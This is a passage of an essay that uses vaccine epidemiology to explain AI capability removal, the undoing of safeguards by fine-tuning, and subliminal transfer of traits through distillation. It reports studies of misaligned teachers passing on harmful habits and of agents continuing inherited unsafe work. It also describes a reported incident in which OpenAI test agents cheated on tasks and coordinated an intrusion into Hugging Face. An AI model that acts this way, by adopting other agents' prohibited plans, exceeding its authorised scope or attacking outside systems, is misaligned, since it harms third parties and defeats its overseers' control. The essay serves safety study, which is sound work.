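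Another check is to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model relearns the subject faster, some of the knowledge has survived. Jain and colleagues used the same logic with their plot twists. The check can't prove that nothing remains, because a different attack might recover more.

Two methods from 2025 aim to pass such tests by changing where the knowledge can be stored. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* starts with ordinary unlearning and then trains a fresh model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. The new model mostly doesn't acquire knowledge that the old one holds but never displays, although distillation can transmit some traits that nobody can see in the outputs. A variant damages the old model's weights with random noise and then retrains it to imitate the same outputs. It came close to the robustness of a model retrained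 on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. O'Brien and colleagues regard this work as a proof of concept, since the models had at most 500 million weights and the attacks lasted no more than 500 steps.

The other method prepares for removal during pretraining. In Anthropic's version, selective gradient masking, developers set aside part of the network and let documents flagged as dangerous change only that part. After training, they delete it. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the deleted biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring it after a standard unlearning method. Filters always miss some dangerous documents, but this matters less here than when filtering alone is used, because the dangerous knowledge in those documents tends to collect in the same part of the network. Developers can also keep one copy of the model with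 the removable part and release another without it.

### Strong and weak resistance

Rosati and colleagues, who borrowed the word "immunization" for defences against harmful fine-tuning, defined what such a defence should achieve. Let h(t) be a model's harmfulness after an attacker has trained it for t steps, φ the highest level that the developer will accept, and T the number of steps that the attacker can afford. Their two kinds of resistance are then:

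Strong resistance: h(t) ≤ φ for every t

Weak resistance: h(t) ≤ φ for every t up to T

They also required that an immunised model remain useful, that the defence work against harmful data that was not used to build it, and that people still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

Strong resistance corresponds to sterilising immunity, since no amount of exposure defeats it. But it can only be strong against a limited class of attacks, because someone with enough data and computing power could overwrite every weight and train a new model. Weak resistance gives partial protection, but unlike a leaky vaccine's, that protection can erode with each exposure. Each training step an attacker takes starts from the weights the last one produced, so progress accumulates even while the model still seems safe. The formula for repeated exposures therefore doesn't apply, and a developer can't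 estimate T by measuring the risk of one step and multiplying.

Most defences have turned out to have a small T. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo earlier methods within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. One defence, adversarial training, simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights to make it fail. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that its strength depends on the simulated attack, so a real attacker may succeed by changing small details, such as the size of the training steps. TAR, a well-known defence of this type, resisted fine-tuning poorly in independent tests and made the model's writing worse.

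By these definitions, filtering gives weak resistance with a much larger T. Like any model that can learn, the filtered models could still learn the missing biology from enough good material. But the attacker has to teach them the subject, whereas a little training was enough to restore the knowledge with most earlier defences.

### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from which it had deliberately removed some hacking ability. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed its models getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it extended their training, although it had not set out to teach them this. It traced the skill to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the reinforcement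 learning tasks. It removed that material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the released model against a version trained without the cuts. Each task concerned a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results, including those for the model's predecessor and a rival open model.

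| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

If we treat the cuts as a vaccine and a solved task as an infection, their efficacy is one minus 81.0 divided by 90.5, or about 10%. This somewhat understates the effect, because each model had three attempts, and repeated attempts make partial protection look weaker. If every task were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from 54% to 42%, an efficacy of about 22%. By either estimate, the model kept most of its ability. Without the cuts, further training would have raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the cuts prevented about a sixth of that rise.

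*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than removing the capability. It succeeded relative to DeepSeek's model, since the released version is behind that model and the version without the cuts to its hacking ability would have been ahead. But the released model, K3.1 Pro, is still a far better hacking tool than K3. K3's refusals also offered little backup protection. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which K3 helped to develop exploits and carry out offensive operations without objecting.

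The timing of the cuts may explain part of the result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts probably didn't remove what K3 had already learned about security. But the timing can't be the whole explanation, because K3 had the same knowledge and solved only a third of the tasks. Moonshot may also have missed some security material. The most likely reason for the bulk of the improvement, though, is that the model became better at programming in general.

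### How general skill rebuilds a specific one

Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing it. Programmers and attackers both have to work out what the code does with unexpected input, follow the data through memory and test each guess, though the attacker then exploits the flaw instead of repairing it. Moonshot's test also supplied the source code and a hint, so it resembled the open-book biology exam, in which the filtered models did well. A model could use general skill in place of much of what the missing training would have taught it.

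Siddiqui and colleagues treat this as a basic limit on capability removal. Even if developers erase a piece of harmful knowledge completely, a capable model may rebuild it from the harmless facts and reasoning steps that remain. A more accurate filter probably wouldn't prevent this, because it should let through the documents that supply those facts.

The biology exam depended much less on reasoning. One question is which mutations appeared repeatedly when a strain of bird flu began to spread through the air between mammals. Researchers found the answer by experiment, and a model that had never read about the experiment would find it very hard to deduce. This may be why removing data had a large effect in one case and a small one in the other, although the two also differed in model size and in when the data was filtered.

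Most real misuse, such as making a weapon, would need both particular facts and the ability to plan, improvise and correct mistakes. Filtering can affect the facts much more than these skills. More capable models may also be able to work out the missing facts. A model with 6.9 billion weights can do little to reconstruct missing science, so its ignorance is weak evidence that a frontier model couldn't do so. This is one reason O'Brien and colleagues call for experiments with larger models.

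### The cost to legitimate users

Knowledge that helps attackers usually has legitimate uses too. Vaccine developers need virology that could also be used to make a pathogen more dangerous. Security teams write exploits to test whether a flaw is serious, and Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. By that argument, the cuts to K3.1 Pro also made it less useful to defenders.

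O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in their filtered models, but their tests were not designed to detect gaps in virology and medical genetics, the loss that matters most here. Their measure of harmless biology used high-school and college questions and left out those two subjects because they overlapped too much with the exam on dangerous knowledge. A doctor or a virologist would be most likely to notice gaps there.

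The filters' removal rates give some idea of how much harmless material may be lost. In the final phase of training, a search for key terms flagged 9.4% of documents, and adding a classifier reduced the share removed to 5.0%. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of the documents flagged by the key-term search as acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, which makes sense in a safety experiment. For a commercial model, better classifiers could reduce the loss of harmless material, but they can't help with documents that are both dangerous and useful.

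A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. This is a weakness of filtering, but for models that stay on a company's servers, it could also make filtering less of a hindrance to legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge, so a vaccine laboratory could use the model with the database while the public used it without. A developer could do the same with the removable part of a network, keeping it for trusted users and removing it for everyone else. Neither arrangement works for a downloadable model, because its developer can't check who is using it and anyone could attach their own database.

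### Capability control as a separate goal

Developers usually treat limits on dangerous abilities as part of alignment, the effort to make models act on human intentions and values. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that capability control needs a different standard from alignment because its limits should hold in every context. Alignment depends on context, which is why presenting a request as educational can work as a jailbreak. Under capability control, a model would never give detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal, regardless of who asked or why.

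On this view, safety training after pretraining is only one of several options. Developers can also filter the training data, alter the weights or put controls around the finished system. Filtering suits open models, because users can remove the other safeguards. Controls around the system suit cases where a model might reconstruct what was filtered out. Siddiqui and colleagues also suspect that most of the loss of usefulness blamed on alignment, such as refusing harmless requests, comes from efforts to limit capabilities. If so, treating the two goals separately would at least show developers how much each one reduces usefulness.

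One objection is that a fully aligned model would need no other limits, because it would decline to use its dangerous abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that a false context can always mislead judgement based on context. A defender of the objection could answer that a model which falls for such tricks isn't fully aligned. But even perfect alignment can't stop someone from downloading a model's weights and training the alignment away, which seems to defeat the objection for open models. The objection is stronger for models that remain on a company's servers, though it relies on a degree of alignment that nobody has yet achieved.

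The opposite objection is that removal is futile, because knowledge in a large model is so interconnected that taking out the dangerous part would damage the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal may not be achievable, but argue that making a capability harder to recover still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited money and skill. The results with filtered models support this argument, at least for specialised facts.

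Their reply is weaker when attackers can share their work. If one well-funded group retrains an open model to restore the capability and publishes the result, everyone else can download it. The difficulty of retraining then protects the public only until the first group publishes, much as a universal jailbreak makes earlier success rates irrelevant. How long that takes depends on how many groups have both the means to restore the capability and a reason to share it.

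## Transmission: vaccines that stop illness but not spread, and what models pass on

Vaccination affects people other than the recipient, so epidemiologists measure protection against spread separately from protection against illness. Publishing a retrained model likewise affects everyone who downloads it.

### Separate efficacies for infection, illness and spread

They divide a vaccine's efficacy into three quantities. VE_S, where S stands for susceptibility, is the reduction in a person's risk of infection. VE_P, where P stands for progression, is the reduction in the risk of illness among people who become infected anyway. VE_I is the reduction in infectiousness, meaning how many others an infected person goes on to infect. A trial that counts illness measures VE_S and VE_P together:

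Efficacy against illness = 1 − (1 − VE_S)(1 − VE_P)

VE_I has no place in this formula because it benefits only other people. Its effect appears in R, the average number of people each case infects at a given level of vaccination. If a share v of the population has had the vaccine and people mix at random, R at the start of an epidemic is:

R = R0[1 − v + v(1 − VE_S)(1 − VE_I)]

The unvaccinated share, 1 − v, counts in full. Vaccinated people are less likely to catch the infection and pass it on to fewer people if they do, so the formula reduces their share for both effects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. The formula leaves out VE_P because it counts someone infected without symptoms the same as someone who is ill. The table shows R for four vaccines when R0 is 3 and everyone is vaccinated.

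| What the vaccine does | Efficacy against illness | R |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents 90% of illness in infected people | 90% | 3.0 |
| Blocks 70% of infections and 66% of illness in people still infected | 90% | 0.9 |
| Blocks 90% of infections | 90% | 0.3 |
| Makes infected people 70% less infectious | 0% | 0.9 |

Two of the three vaccines with 90% efficacy against illness would end the epidemic, and the third has no effect on it. The vaccine that only reduces infectiousness would look worthless in a trial that counted illness. If only 80% of people have the vaccine that blocks 70% of infections, R is 1.3 and the epidemic grows. Coverage must be slightly more than 95% to bring R below 1.

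The formula treats symptoms and infectiousness as unrelated, which is often wrong. Coughing spreads some germs, so preventing the cough may reduce transmission. Suppose that infected people without symptoms are 60% as infectious as those with symptoms, as in one version of the cholera model from Mayotte, and that everyone infected would fall ill without the vaccine. A vaccine that prevents 90% of illness would then have a VE_I of 36% and lower R from 3 to 1.9. But people who feel well are less likely to stay at home, which could cancel the gain. Researchers therefore have to measure VE_I and can't deduce it from VE_P.

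### Whooping cough in baboons

The acellular vaccine against whooping cough, made from a few purified parts of the bacterium, is one of the clearest examples of a vaccine that prevents illness without preventing infection. It replaced the whole-cell vaccine in the United States in 1997. According to *Mucosal IgA Antibodies are Critical for Bacterial Clearance of Bordetella pertussis*, the older vaccine had nearly ended whooping cough as a public health problem but caused sore injection sites, occasional high fevers and sometimes more serious reactions. Cases have gradually risen since the late 1990s.

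Warfel and Merkel, at the US Food and Drug Administration, studied the acellular and whole-cell pertussis vaccines in infant baboons, which develop a cough much like a child's. *The Pertussis resurgence* describes how they gave some animals one vaccine, some the other and some neither, then exposed them all to a mist containing the bacteria. The unvaccinated animals became severely ill, while neither vaccinated group had symptoms.

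*The relationship between mucosal immunity, nasopharyngeal carriage, asymptomatic transmission and the resurgence* reports that, in repeated swabs, the animals given the whole-cell vaccine carried the bacteria for 18 days on average, at low density. The unvaccinated animals carried them for 30 days and those given the acellular vaccine for 35, both at high density. The researchers also housed infected but healthy-looking animals from the acellular group with unvaccinated baboons that had not breathed the mist, and these cage mates caught the infection.

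In these animals, the acellular vaccine had a VE_P close to 100% and a VE_S close to zero. *Vaccine-Induced Cellular Immunity against Bordetella pertussis* reports that the vaccine also failed to prevent colonisation when baboons caught the bacteria from each other, so the failure wasn't just a result of the heavy artificial dose. VE_I is less certain. The cage experiment shows that animals without symptoms can transmit the infection, but they may do so less readily than coughing ones, and caged animals have closer contact than most children. The experiment also doesn't settle why whooping cough has become more common, since antibody levels fall faster after the acellular vaccine and vaccination may have favoured altered strains.

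### COVID-19 in California's prisons

COVID-19 vaccination partly reduced the spread of the virus. The Connecticut prison study addressed VE_S by comparing how easily vaccinated and unvaccinated residents caught the virus. A California study addressed VE_I by examining how often infected residents passed it to a cellmate, using records from all 35 of the state's adult prisons between December 2021 and May 2022, when Omicron was circulating.

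The researchers identified 1,226 cases in residents who shared a closed-door cell with someone who had just tested negative. Of these, 953 were in vaccinated people and 273 in unvaccinated people. They matched the two groups by prison, date and likelihood of being vaccinated, then followed the cellmates' later tests.

The virus spread to the cellmate in 36% of the unvaccinated cases and 28% of the vaccinated ones. After adjusting for the length of exposure, the cellmate's own immunity and the amount of virus in the prison, the researchers estimated that vaccination reduced the risk of transmission by 22% (95% interval 6% to 36%). Earlier infection reduced it by 23%, and the two together by 40%. Each additional dose was associated with a further 11% reduction, and the effect weakened with time since the last dose.

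People who accept vaccination may differ from those who refuse it in ways that matching does not remove, and some of the results weakened when the researchers changed their assumptions about when a case was infectious. Prison staff also isolated most cases within three days, so the figures cover a few days of close contact rather than a whole infection. The study is still reasonable evidence that the vaccines reduced spread, though not by much. A VE_I of 22% alone would lower R from 3 to 2.3. Combined with a VE_S of 50%, it would lower R to about 1.2, compared with 1.5 from the VE_S alone.

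### How a model could pass something on

For a language model, VE_P corresponds to how much safety training reduces visible misbehaviour. VE_I would correspond to how much it reduces what other systems acquire from the model, and VE_S to how well a receiving system resists acquiring it.

An infected baboon can breathe out bacteria even if it has no cough, whereas a model affects other systems only through what it writes and does, unless someone copies its weights. If only harmful output could transmit anything harmful, a model that never produced any would be safe to learn from, and a high VE_P would guarantee a high VE_I. That guarantee would fail if output that looks harmless could carry a harmful trait or skill.

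### Traits passed through training data

Developers often use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, to cheaply produce a smaller model with similar abilities. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can also transmit traits with no visible connection to the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the study as published in *Nature*. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, the "teacher", a preference such as a love of owls, and had it produce only numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time when questioned, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned,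 and the researchers removed numbers with negative associations from its output. The student still produced harmful answers.

A rough explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. A preference slightly changes many of the teacher's outputs, including its choice of numbers. Training the student to reproduce those numbers changes its weights in a way that also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a formal version of this argument, which holds under certain conditions. A different model might need quite different changes to produce the same numbers, and those changes need not give it a preference for owls.

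Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. Tang and colleagues tested how closely the two must match, using families of small open models that differ in their starting weights, their training data or the order of that data. They counted the runs in which the student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than in any control run, and measured how much stronger it was than in a matched control. The table shows their results for students trained on numbers. All the models are from the Pythia family, except in the last row, which pairs Pythia with OLMo.

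| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

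Transmission did not strictly require models to share any one property, but it was usually rare and weak between different models. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. Tang and colleagues also found that the ability to transmit a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately during pretraining. Some versions of a model transmitted preferences well but acquired them poorly, and others did the reverse. Researchers therefore need to measure a model's infectiousness and susceptibility separately, as they do in people.

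Filtering the data is difficult because the signal may not be in any one example. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that preserved only how often each number appeared. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A reviewer checking the sequences one at a time would find nothing suspicious to remove.

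### Disagreement about how robust the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that subliminal learning came from one method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights alone. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty prompt, against a baseline of 9%. Habits that survive inoculation prompting can depend on the prompt in the same way.

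Later experiments contradict the claim that LoRA is necessary. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a Pythia model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that training all the weights required far more data than using LoRA. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, compared with 87% when it was trained with the smallest possible LoRA addition. Other restrictions on how far training could change the model also strengthened the effect. A developer who limits those changes as a precaution may therefore make the student more likely to pick up the teacher's traits.

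Preferences can also pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose, even after researchers have removed every explicit reference to them. But Feng, Springer and colleagues note that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of the preference in such text. Better screening might therefore help more with this kind of transmission than with transmission through numbers.

### Unsafe habits and misaligned teachers

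The method that transmitted a love of owls can also transmit dangerous habits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), researchers trained a teacher agent to prefer deleting things and then had it plan safe tasks, such as listing files. They discarded every plan that contained a word related to deletion and trained a student on the rest. They then tested the student on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

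In a simulated environment where actions had consequences, 33.9% of the student's attempts ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. The rate of destructive first choices ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Part of the increase in these choices came from distillation in general, because students of a harmless teacher also showed some increase. That part disappeared once the agents could investigate before acting, but the effect of the teacher's bias remained.

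Misalignment can spread even when the student never trains on the teacher's writing. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied a form of distillation in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores how likely it would have been to write each fragment. Misalignment passed to the student through these scores, and more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's own answers. The data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher determined where it appeared most strongly. Aligned teachers restored the alignment of misaligned students in the same way.

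In all these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher a trait that it showed openly. None of them tested the closest parallel to a disease-blocking vaccine, which would be a teacher with a bad trait that safety training had hidden. Such a teacher should have less to transmit if the training had weakened the underlying propensity. But if the training had only taught it to behave well on familiar kinds of request, the trait might still influence its other outputs and reach the student through them.

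### Capability passed through harmless-looking answers

Models can also pass on skills. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that harmless-looking answers from a well-protected model can improve another model's performance on harmful tasks, although the protections reduce the improvement.

This can happen even if the protected model refuses every harmful request and gets a perfect score on a test of visible misbehaviour. In vaccine terms, its VE_P would be complete but its VE_I only partial. The likely reason is that useful and dangerous skills overlap, which also limited Moonshot's attempt to reduce Kimi's hacking ability. The answers that pass on the skill are hard to refuse because legitimate users want them too.

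Unlike an infection that spreads through ordinary contact, this kind of transmission requires someone to decide to train one model on another's answers. A company can try to detect and block customers who collect answers for this purpose, but it can't control what happens to answers it has already supplied.

### Unsafe conduct passed between agents

AI agents can influence each other without any training, by reading the messages, files and unfinished work that other agents leave. This does not change the weights, so in the vaccine analogy the host is a session, meaning one running copy of a model with its current instructions and history. Resetting the session removes the influence.

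*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the Chinese technology company Tencent, treats the spread of unsafe behaviour between AI agents as an epidemic with three processes. In spontaneous deviation, an agent starts doing something prohibited during a legitimate task. In contagion, another agent receives the unsafe plan and adopts it. In recovery, an affected agent returns to safe behaviour, or someone isolates or resets it.

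Spontaneous deviations follow the same arithmetic as repeated exposure, so even a very rare one becomes likely over enough decisions. What happens next depends on how readily the behaviour spreads. In the simplest version of the model:

R0 = d × q

Here d is the average number of sessions that receive unsafe work from an affected session before it recovers, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the behaviour. Suppose each affected session reaches two others. If q is 40%, R0 is 0.8 and the behaviour dies out, but if q is 85%, R0 is 1.7 and it may spread widely. If spontaneous deviations become rarer, fewer outbreaks begin, but R0 doesn't change.

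Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents continue unsafe work. They built 20 simulated scenarios, covering subjects such as customer refunds, medical data and software releases, and gave each agent a normal task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or unfinished work in which a previous agent was already pursuing the same prohibited goal. They counted harm only if the agent carried out the prohibited action. These are the results for the four models in the main comparison:

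| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The Qwen model complied with almost everything, so inherited work made little difference. The GLM models are more informative because they usually avoided harm when asked directly, but were much more likely to cause it when the same action appeared to have already started. An agent's resistance to harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat another agent's unsafe work.

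The experiment involved only one handover, so recipients had no chance to pass the behaviour on. It therefore does not show a self-sustaining outbreak, and Wu and colleagues do not estimate R0. A model with weakened refusals wrote the unsafe work, which may differ from what agents produce when they go wrong on their own. Wu and colleagues ran each scenario only once per condition. Even finding no harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so these results cannot establish that spontaneous deviations are rare.

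In 60 further runs, the DeepSeek model received only part of the unsafe history and never carried out the prohibited action. But these runs were not recoveries, because all of them stalled or ran out of time before the model could complete the task safely.

### The message board at OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how unsafe conduct can spread among agents outside a designed experiment. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were meant to work separately set up a shared message board, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

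*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during its main phase quickly joined in.

Some of this looks like contagion. OpenAI says one of the patterns behind the incident was agents adopting goals from one another. One agent recognised that it should not act against an outside company and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents read the board and declined to take part, and some objected to particular tactics.

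A common cause probably explains some of the misbehaviour too. When many wedding guests fall ill, they may have infected each other or eaten the same bad fish. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same model, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any of its models. Many agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, so they might have misbehaved without it, though not on the same scale.

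The 90% figure covers only agents that were active on the board, and it does not show how many would have acted the same way without the others' messages, so it is not an estimate of q. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and warn that these agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI ran the evaluations without the full safeguards of its public products, so the incident was not a fair test of those products. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. The company is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should make them less susceptible, and isolating them more strictly, which should reduce their contacts.

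### Which routes refusal training closes

Refusal training does block the most direct route of transmission. If a model never writes a harmful answer, no other model can train on that answer and no agent can act on it. To that extent, its protection against misbehaviour (VE_P) also reduces spread (VE_I), just as preventing a cough would stop a germ that spread only by coughing.

Safety training that suppresses misbehaviour has much less effect on what a model passes on through harmless-looking output, because the model has no reason to refuse to write a list of numbers or answer an innocent question. To stop unwanted traits from spreading, developers need to check the teacher model as well as its data, and may be safer distilling from a model unrelated to the student. Training that changes the teacher's propensities should also help. Whether to limit the spread of capabilities is a harder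 choice, because a model that passed on less skill would probably also be less useful to its users.

When one agent passes a harmful action to another, refusal training gives the recipient some protection, but the GLM results suggest that this protection weakens if the action is already in progress. Wu and colleagues propose that agents should check whether the current user has authorised an action before continuing it, and should learn to abandon unsafe plans they have already adopted, but they have not tested these measures. Isolation and quick resets would also help by reducing the number of sessions that an affected agent reaches. That number and the chance of adoption are both factors in R0, so halving each would cut R0 by three-quarters. A lower R0 would limit spread among agents but would not hinder a lone misuser, who needs only one compliant model.

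## Whether suppressing symptoms favours worse or better hidden forms

Vaccination can make strains that do well in vaccinated hosts more common, and these may be more or less dangerous than the strains they replace. Safety training could have a similar effect if it removes only the misbehaviour that developers can see.

### The imperfect-vaccine hypothesis

*The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* (Boots, 2015) explains why evolution often doesn't make diseases mild, even though a pathogen that kills its host quickly has little time to spread. A strain that multiplies faster inside its host produces more copies to pass on but also does more damage, so it spreads at a higher rate for a shorter time. The most successful strains balance the rate of spread against its duration.

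In 2001, Gandon and co-workers argued that some vaccines would upset this balance, an idea now called the imperfect-vaccine hypothesis. If a vaccine keeps infected hosts alive but doesn't stop them spreading the pathogen, the early death of hosts no longer holds back the deadliest strains. The pathogen may then evolve greater virulence, which here means deadliness to unvaccinated hosts.

Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, set out the argument with a formula from standard epidemic models. The number of others that one case infects is proportional to

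β / (ν + α)

Here β is the rate at which an infected host infects others, ν is the rate of recovery and α is the rate at which the infection kills. An infection ends in recovery or death, so it lasts 1/(ν + α) on average.

Suppose β grows with the square root of α, so a strain four times as deadly spreads twice as fast. The formula is then highest when α equals ν, and half of the infected hosts die. If every host gets a vaccine that cuts the death rate by 80% and leaves β unchanged, the denominator becomes ν + 0.2α, and the most successful strain has an α five times as high as before.

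| Strain | Deaths among infected vaccinated hosts | Deaths among infected unvaccinated hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful before vaccination | 17% | 50% |
| Most successful once everyone is vaccinated | 50% | 83% |

The vaccine at first cuts deaths from 50% to 17%. After the deadlier strain takes over, deaths among vaccinated hosts return to 50%, and unvaccinated hosts die much more often than before. The square-root curve is only an assumption, but Bull and Antia describe the same pattern for trade-offs with this general shape.

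An infection-blocking vaccine has no such effect. If it prevents 80% of infections, it cuts every strain's chances of spreading by 80%, so the strains' ranking doesn't change. A vaccine that makes infected hosts less contagious by the same fraction for every strain also leaves the ranking unchanged. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of the theory, notes that this may not hold when one host can carry several strains at once.

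The prediction is less certain for vaccines that slow the pathogen's growth. A pathogen might respond by multiplying faster, which would make it deadlier to the unvaccinated. It might instead change the molecule that the immune system recognises, which biologists call escape. An escaped strain infects vaccinated hosts more easily but is no more harmful to anyone else. Gandon and co-workers left escape out of their model, and Bull and Antia point out that microbes usually become resistant to drugs by escape rather than by growing faster.

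Some evidence supports the more worrying response. According to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*, malaria parasites became more virulent as researchers passed them through a series of mice that had received a growth-blocking vaccine. But by design, a mouse's death in such experiments never deprives the parasites of a chance to spread, so something other than the removal of that penalty must have driven the change.

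### Lethal strains of Marek's disease

Marek's disease, the poultry infection discussed in much of the popular writing on leaky vaccines, is a better test. The virus causes tumours and paralysis in chickens. Infected birds shed it from their feather follicles into dust, which other birds inhale. Farmers have vaccinated against it since 1970, but vaccinated birds can still catch and shed the virus.

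In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) divided 200 day-old chicks into ten groups and vaccinated five of the groups. Eight days later, they infected one vaccinated and one unvaccinated group with each of five strains. The mildest strain killed 60% of the unvaccinated birds over two months, while the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days. Only a few vaccinated birds died, late in the experiment and only from the most virulent strains.

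On any given day, vaccinated birds shed less virus than unvaccinated birds with the same strain. But unvaccinated birds with the deadliest strains died before they shed much, whereas vaccinated birds went on shedding for weeks. Over the whole infection, vaccination made birds shed less of the mildest strain but several orders of magnitude more of the deadliest. Vaccinated birds shed more of the deadliest strain in total than of the mildest.

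The researchers then tested whether this extra virus spread. They infected groups of ten birds and housed each group with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds infected with the two deadliest strains died within ten days, and none of their companions caught the virus. Vaccinated birds infected with the same strains lived for at least thirty days, and all of their companions became infected and died. A third strain, which took only about a day longer to kill half of the unvaccinated birds, spread even when the infected birds were unvaccinated, but vaccinating them led to their companions becoming infected about nine days sooner.

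Antibodies from a vaccinated mother had a similar effect. The deadliest strain infected no companions when the infected chicks came from unvaccinated hens, but all of them when the chicks came from vaccinated hens. In commercial chickens, it infected every companion, vaccinated or not. Vaccination kept the vaccinated companions alive, so they were infectious for about two weeks longer, which would help the strain keep circulating.

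These experiments show that vaccination lets lethal strains spread, but Read and colleagues stress that they don't show vaccination created those strains. A more severe form of the disease was already appearing in the 1950s, before there was a vaccine. Farmers have since halved the lifespan of meat chickens and raised more uniform birds, either of which could also favour a more virulent virus, and crowding may have contributed too. *Livestock disease resilience*, a later review, still considers it plausible that vaccines drive the virus to evolve greater virulence, but finds no direct evidence of this from transmission studies.

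A larger experiment found that unvaccinated birds fared better when they caught the virus from vaccinated birds. Bailey, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, placed more than a thousand healthy, unvaccinated chickens with infected ones for two days. Nearly all of them caught the virus, whether or not the infected birds had been vaccinated. But only 53% of those infected by vaccinated birds developed visible disease, compared with 98% of those infected by unvaccinated birds. The death rate was also about six times as high in the second group. Vaccinated birds carried less virus and probably passed on a smaller dose.

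The two sets of results are compatible. Bailey and colleagues used a strain mild enough that unvaccinated birds lived to spread it, so vaccination could hardly increase the number of infections, but it could make them milder. When a strain normally kills too fast to spread, vaccination allows it to infect many birds, and the companions in the earlier experiment died despite receiving a smaller dose.

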